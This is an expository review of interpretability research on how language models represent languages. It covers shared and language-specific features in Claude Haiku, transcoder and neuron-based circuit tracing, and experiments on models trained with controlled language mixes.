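To measure how many features languages share, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation. They divided the number active in both by the number active in either, and compared the result with that for unrelated paragraphs. Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more widely shared. Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with no common alphabet (English and Chinese, or French and Chinese).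 Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features in Haiku was more than twice that in the smaller model.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that the overlap also increases with the length of the text. This could be an artefact, since a longer text gives stray features more chances to activate in both languages. To test this, the researchers compared single sentences from the beginning and end of matching English and French paragraphs. The final sentences overlapped more than the first ones. The pattern reversed for unrelated paragraphs, which suggests that features active late in a text are more closely tied to its meaning.

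These results are preliminary, but they affect how to interpret any count of language-specific features. A study that uses short, isolated sentences will probably find less sharing between languages than one that uses long passages, even in the same model.

### Replacing Claude's language features

Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by replacing one part at a time:

| Part replaced | Location | Replacement | Output |
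|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, last token | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Early layers, on the word for "small" | Features for "hot" from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | First few layers, last token | Another language's detection features | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

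The language swap is precise in a way that language accuracy cannot capture, because the model gives the right word in the new language.

The researchers give no figure in the text for how strong the language edit had to be, so it is hard to say whether Claude's language features control the output at ordinary levels or only when exaggerated. For the operation swap, they had to raise the new features to six times their activation in a normal synonym prompt, and the output generally changed at about four times. They call this strength unnatural.

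The experiment also involved whole groups of features, so it does not show that Claude has a single feature for French output. Related work suggests such a feature may not exist. *Circuit Tracing* examined twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. Similarly, a feature for an opening quotation mark in French could control the language in the experiment's prompt but do nothing in the middle of a French sentence.

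The location of Claude's language features seems to conflict with the steering results in Gemma, where single features switched the language best in late layers. The transcoder may explain the difference. A cross-layer feature reads from one layer but writes to many, so editing an "early" feature can directly change much later layers too. The editing method also holds the changes fixed up to a chosen layer, which prevents the layers in between from undoing them. An ordinary steering vector added in an early layer has neither advantage.

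Cross-layer transcoders can also make a feature appear to be in an earlier layer than it is. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed them all into features in layer 1. If Claude renews its representation of the language in every layer, the graph may show this as a few early features. This makes the graph simpler but would mislead anyone trying to locate the computation.

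### English as the default output

In Haiku's circuit, the shared features for "large" often promote the English word directly, whereas words in other languages depend more on features specific to one word in one language. The features for an English quotation mark have only a weak and mixed direct effect on English output.

English quotation features promote English output mainly by suppressing features that inhibit it. In Lindsey and colleagues' example, the strongest negative connection from an English quotation feature leads to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages and suppresses it in others, especially English. Suppressing that second feature allows the model to produce the English word. English is thus partly the model's default when no features promote another language.

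This would help explain why researchers keep finding weak English features in sparse autoencoders. If English output needs little active support, a dictionary has less English signal to learn. It would also fit with the finding that LAPE neurons can switch Llama to English. But Llama is a different model, and none of the steering studies tested for this kind of double suppression.

### Models trained on known shares of five languages

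Anthropic does not publish the mix of languages in Claude's training data, so the Haiku study cannot show how much of the English default comes from that mix. Harrasse and colleagues controlled the mix by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained four 12-layer models on web text, each with about 178 million parameters, and four 4-layer models on simple stories, each with about 69 million. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, with the rest divided equally among the other languages. They also trained a 12-layer model with no English and included Llama 3.2 1B for comparison.

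All of the team's own models used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of the five languages, and the transcoders were trained on activations sampled equally from each language. This removes two common sources of bias toward English. The team traced the circuits with circuit-tracer, an open-source library that Anthropic says two of its research fellows developed.

Like LAPE, Harrasse and colleagues used entropy across languages as a score, calculating it from each feature's activity. They did this both on the 100 text samples that activated each feature most strongly and on a general set of 600,000 sequences. In both cases, the average score in the 12-layer models was low in early layers, high in the middle and lower again toward the end. Llama showed the same pattern. The 4-layer models did not, so a model may need a certain depth before it separates shared processing from language-specific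 processing.

The general score probably understates how selective the features that fire most often are, because it counts a 16-token sequence as active if the feature fires on at least one token. Suppose a feature fires on 50% of French tokens and 5% of English ones, independently from token to token. It will fire in nearly every French sequence and in 56% of English ones, since 1 − 0.95¹⁶ is about 0.56. The tenfold difference between tokens becomes less than twofold between sequences. Scoring only the strongest samples avoids this problem but leaves out the feature's ordinary activity.

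The model trained without English still shared representations across languages in its middle layers, with the highest entropy in layers 5 and 6. Shared representations therefore don't require English, or any dominant language, though models trained mostly on English may still align them with English. But features used to predict function words, such as the word after "une tasse" ("a cup"), were largely specific to one language. The antonym prompts given to Claude have content words as answers, so they may make its processing look more language-independent than it is in running text.

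### A few features that are almost always active

Harrasse and colleagues traced the choice of output language mainly to groups of features in the last layers. Within each language, a few features were active on 50% to 100% of tokens. They were usually inactive only at the start of a sequence, where the language was still ambiguous, especially between French, English and German. A language feature should behave this way if it represents the context rather than individual words.

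In the attribution graphs, early features and the tokens themselves contribute heavily to these late features. The paper describes the late features as reading language identity linearly from the early layers. This linearity is partly built into the method, because freezing the rest of the model turns every feature's input into a sum. The relative sizes of the terms in that sum are more informative, and they suggest that much of the language signal reaches the end of the model without passing through the shared features in the middle.

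Harrasse and colleagues found fewer high-frequency features for the dominant language than for the others, both in their own models and in Llama. They trained their transcoders on equal amounts of each language, so this result cannot come from dictionaries trained mainly on English splitting it into many narrow features. It supports the idea that English features are hard to find because the model itself treats its dominant language as a default, as Haiku's circuit also suggests. Splitting may still account for part of the shortage in English-heavy dictionaries such as Llama Scope.

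The team tested the late features by setting those for one language to zero and adding those for another, at the activations they had on a translated prompt. In one example, the prompt listed the seasons and ended with "are the four". The swap substantially improved the target-language word's rank among possible next tokens, but making it the top prediction usually required changing more features or trying different strengths.

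An edit can greatly improve a word's rank without changing the output. If the French word rises from 500th place to third, a model that picks the most likely token still answers in English. Harrasse and colleagues conclude that interventions on these features can reliably shift the output language. Their description of the experiment supports a weaker claim, that intervening on the features moves the model strongly toward the target language but often isn't enough by itself to complete the switch.

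This result and Haiku's operation swap both suggest that setting a feature to its natural activation is often not enough to change the answer, probably because the edit replaces only part of the evidence. The rest of the prompt is still in the original language, and the unedited features and the transcoder's errors can still carry that information.

Harrasse and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of their model on Arabic, Chinese or German, then updated the transcoder to match. The late layers changed most, and the features that changed most tended to promote words in the new language more strongly. Like the swap, this suggests that much of the machinery for the output language is near the end of the model. It is not independent proof, because training on German text should make a model more likely to write German whatever the mechanism.

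### Does circuit tracing need a transcoder?

Neither Haiku's antonym circuit nor the circuits in the five-language models have been matched with a neuron circuit. A comparison would be useful because transcoders, unlike neurons, need extra training and leave reconstruction error. Harrasse and colleagues needed thousands of GPU-hours to train their models and transcoders.

*Circuit Tracing* compares transcoders with neurons on general text but does not report the results by language. Its neuron baseline sets every neuron below a chosen activation threshold to zero. Over a range of thresholds, both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders gave a much better trade-off between interpretability, sparsity and accuracy. They also did substantially better than thresholded neurons on the paper's measures of the attribution graphs. The researchers nonetheless say that neurons can replace transcoders in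 their method and still produce useful insights.

Arora and colleagues object that this comparison changes two things at once by replacing the transcoder and removing neurons with low activations. A weakly active neuron can have a large effect if its output vector is long or if later layers are sensitive to it. *Circuit Tracing* does not include a cleaner test, which would keep all the neurons, trace their effects with the same gradient-based method and prune only those that contribute little to the answer.

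Their own approach scores a neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it. Like Anthropic's method, it freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors. It also has to deal with the nonlinearity inside each neuron, which a transcoder avoids by replacing the whole block. In Llama, a neuron's value $\sigma(g)\,u$ can be rewritten as

$$h = s\,g\,u$$

where $s$ is a factor that depends on $g$. The method freezes $s$, but $g$ and $u$ both still grow in proportion to the input $x$. Doubling the input would therefore quadruple $h$, and multiplying the input by the gradient gives

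$$x \cdot \nabla h = 2h$$

This counts every contribution twice. Halving the gradient at each such product makes the contributions add up to the neuron's value. Without this correction, a path through five MLP blocks would count 32 times.

This scoring closed the gap between neurons and SAE features on subject–verb agreement, but Arora and colleagues did not run that benchmark with transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* compares transcoder features only with thresholded neurons, so neither paper shows whether well-chosen neurons would match a cross-layer transcoder.

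Arora and colleagues also repeated some of Anthropic's case studies with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found 257 neurons with a substantial effect and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". One of the "capital" neurons, in layer 3, responds to English, and another, in layer 4, responds to several languages, which is a small example of the move from language-specific to shared processing.

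### Language neurons in Llama's antonym circuit

In the neuron study, Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the opposites of six words in nine languages, making 54 prompts. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They then checked how well each neuron's contribution separated one language from the other eight.

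The study found hundreds of neurons that strongly marked the language, and tens that marked either the word's meaning or its general category, such as temperature. The number of language neurons peaked in the final layers. Neurons for meaning were in the early and middle layers, and those for categories were only in the middle layers. This pattern resembles the arrangement of features in Haiku, and the study found it without a learned dictionary of features.

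This table gives the neuron with the largest positive average contribution for six of the languages. Each of these neurons separated its language perfectly from the other eight.

| Language | Layer (0–31) | Automatic description, shortened | Contribution in that language | Contribution in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 31 | Hindi conjunctions | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| Arabic | 31 | Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes | 9.4% | 0.0% |
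| German | 31 | French or German phrases | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| French | 26 | French connectors or conjunctions | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| English | 0 | The word "Answer" | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Italian | 27 | Forms of "to be" and auxiliary verbs | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The English neuron shows why perfect separation is weaker evidence than it sounds. The six prompts in each language differ only in the word they ask about, and all the English ones contain "Answer", so a neuron that detects only that word can separate English perfectly on this test. A neuron that responds to the German word for "opposite" could do the same for German. More varied prompts would help distinguish language neurons from neurons that recognise the template.

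Another problem is that the test omitted some languages. A neuron in layer 24 also separated German perfectly from the other languages tested, although it is described as responding to Dutch articles and conjunctions. Dutch was not among the nine languages, so the test could not distinguish a German neuron from a Dutch one. The German neuron in Pythia had the same weakness.

The Hindi neuron accounts for almost a quarter of the score on Hindi prompts and none of it on the others. It could be a neuron for Hindi output in general, or at least for the kind of token that begins a Hindi answer. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that controls the output language, but they give no figures for the effect of switching this one off. In the state-capitals task, they did find a neuron that could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most examples.

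Their account of the language neurons also includes no swap like the one in Haiku, where replacing a group of features changed the language but kept the meaning. Editing the LAPE neurons in *CLaS-Bench* switched the output language of the same Llama model, which is some evidence that neurons could do this. But that edit involved thousands of neurons, so it doesn't show how many neurons from the antonym circuit would be enough to turn "big" into "grand".

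A transcoder therefore seems unnecessary for identifying the main parts of the antonym circuit. It may still make the circuit much easier to read and edit, because a few dozen features could replace hundreds of neurons. Testing this would require tracing the same prompts in one model with both features and neurons, then comparing how many of each must be edited to change the language without changing the meaning. Outside researchers could run this comparison on the models and transcoders that Harrasse and colleagues have released. Claude's weights are private, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a neuron-level comparison for its language features.
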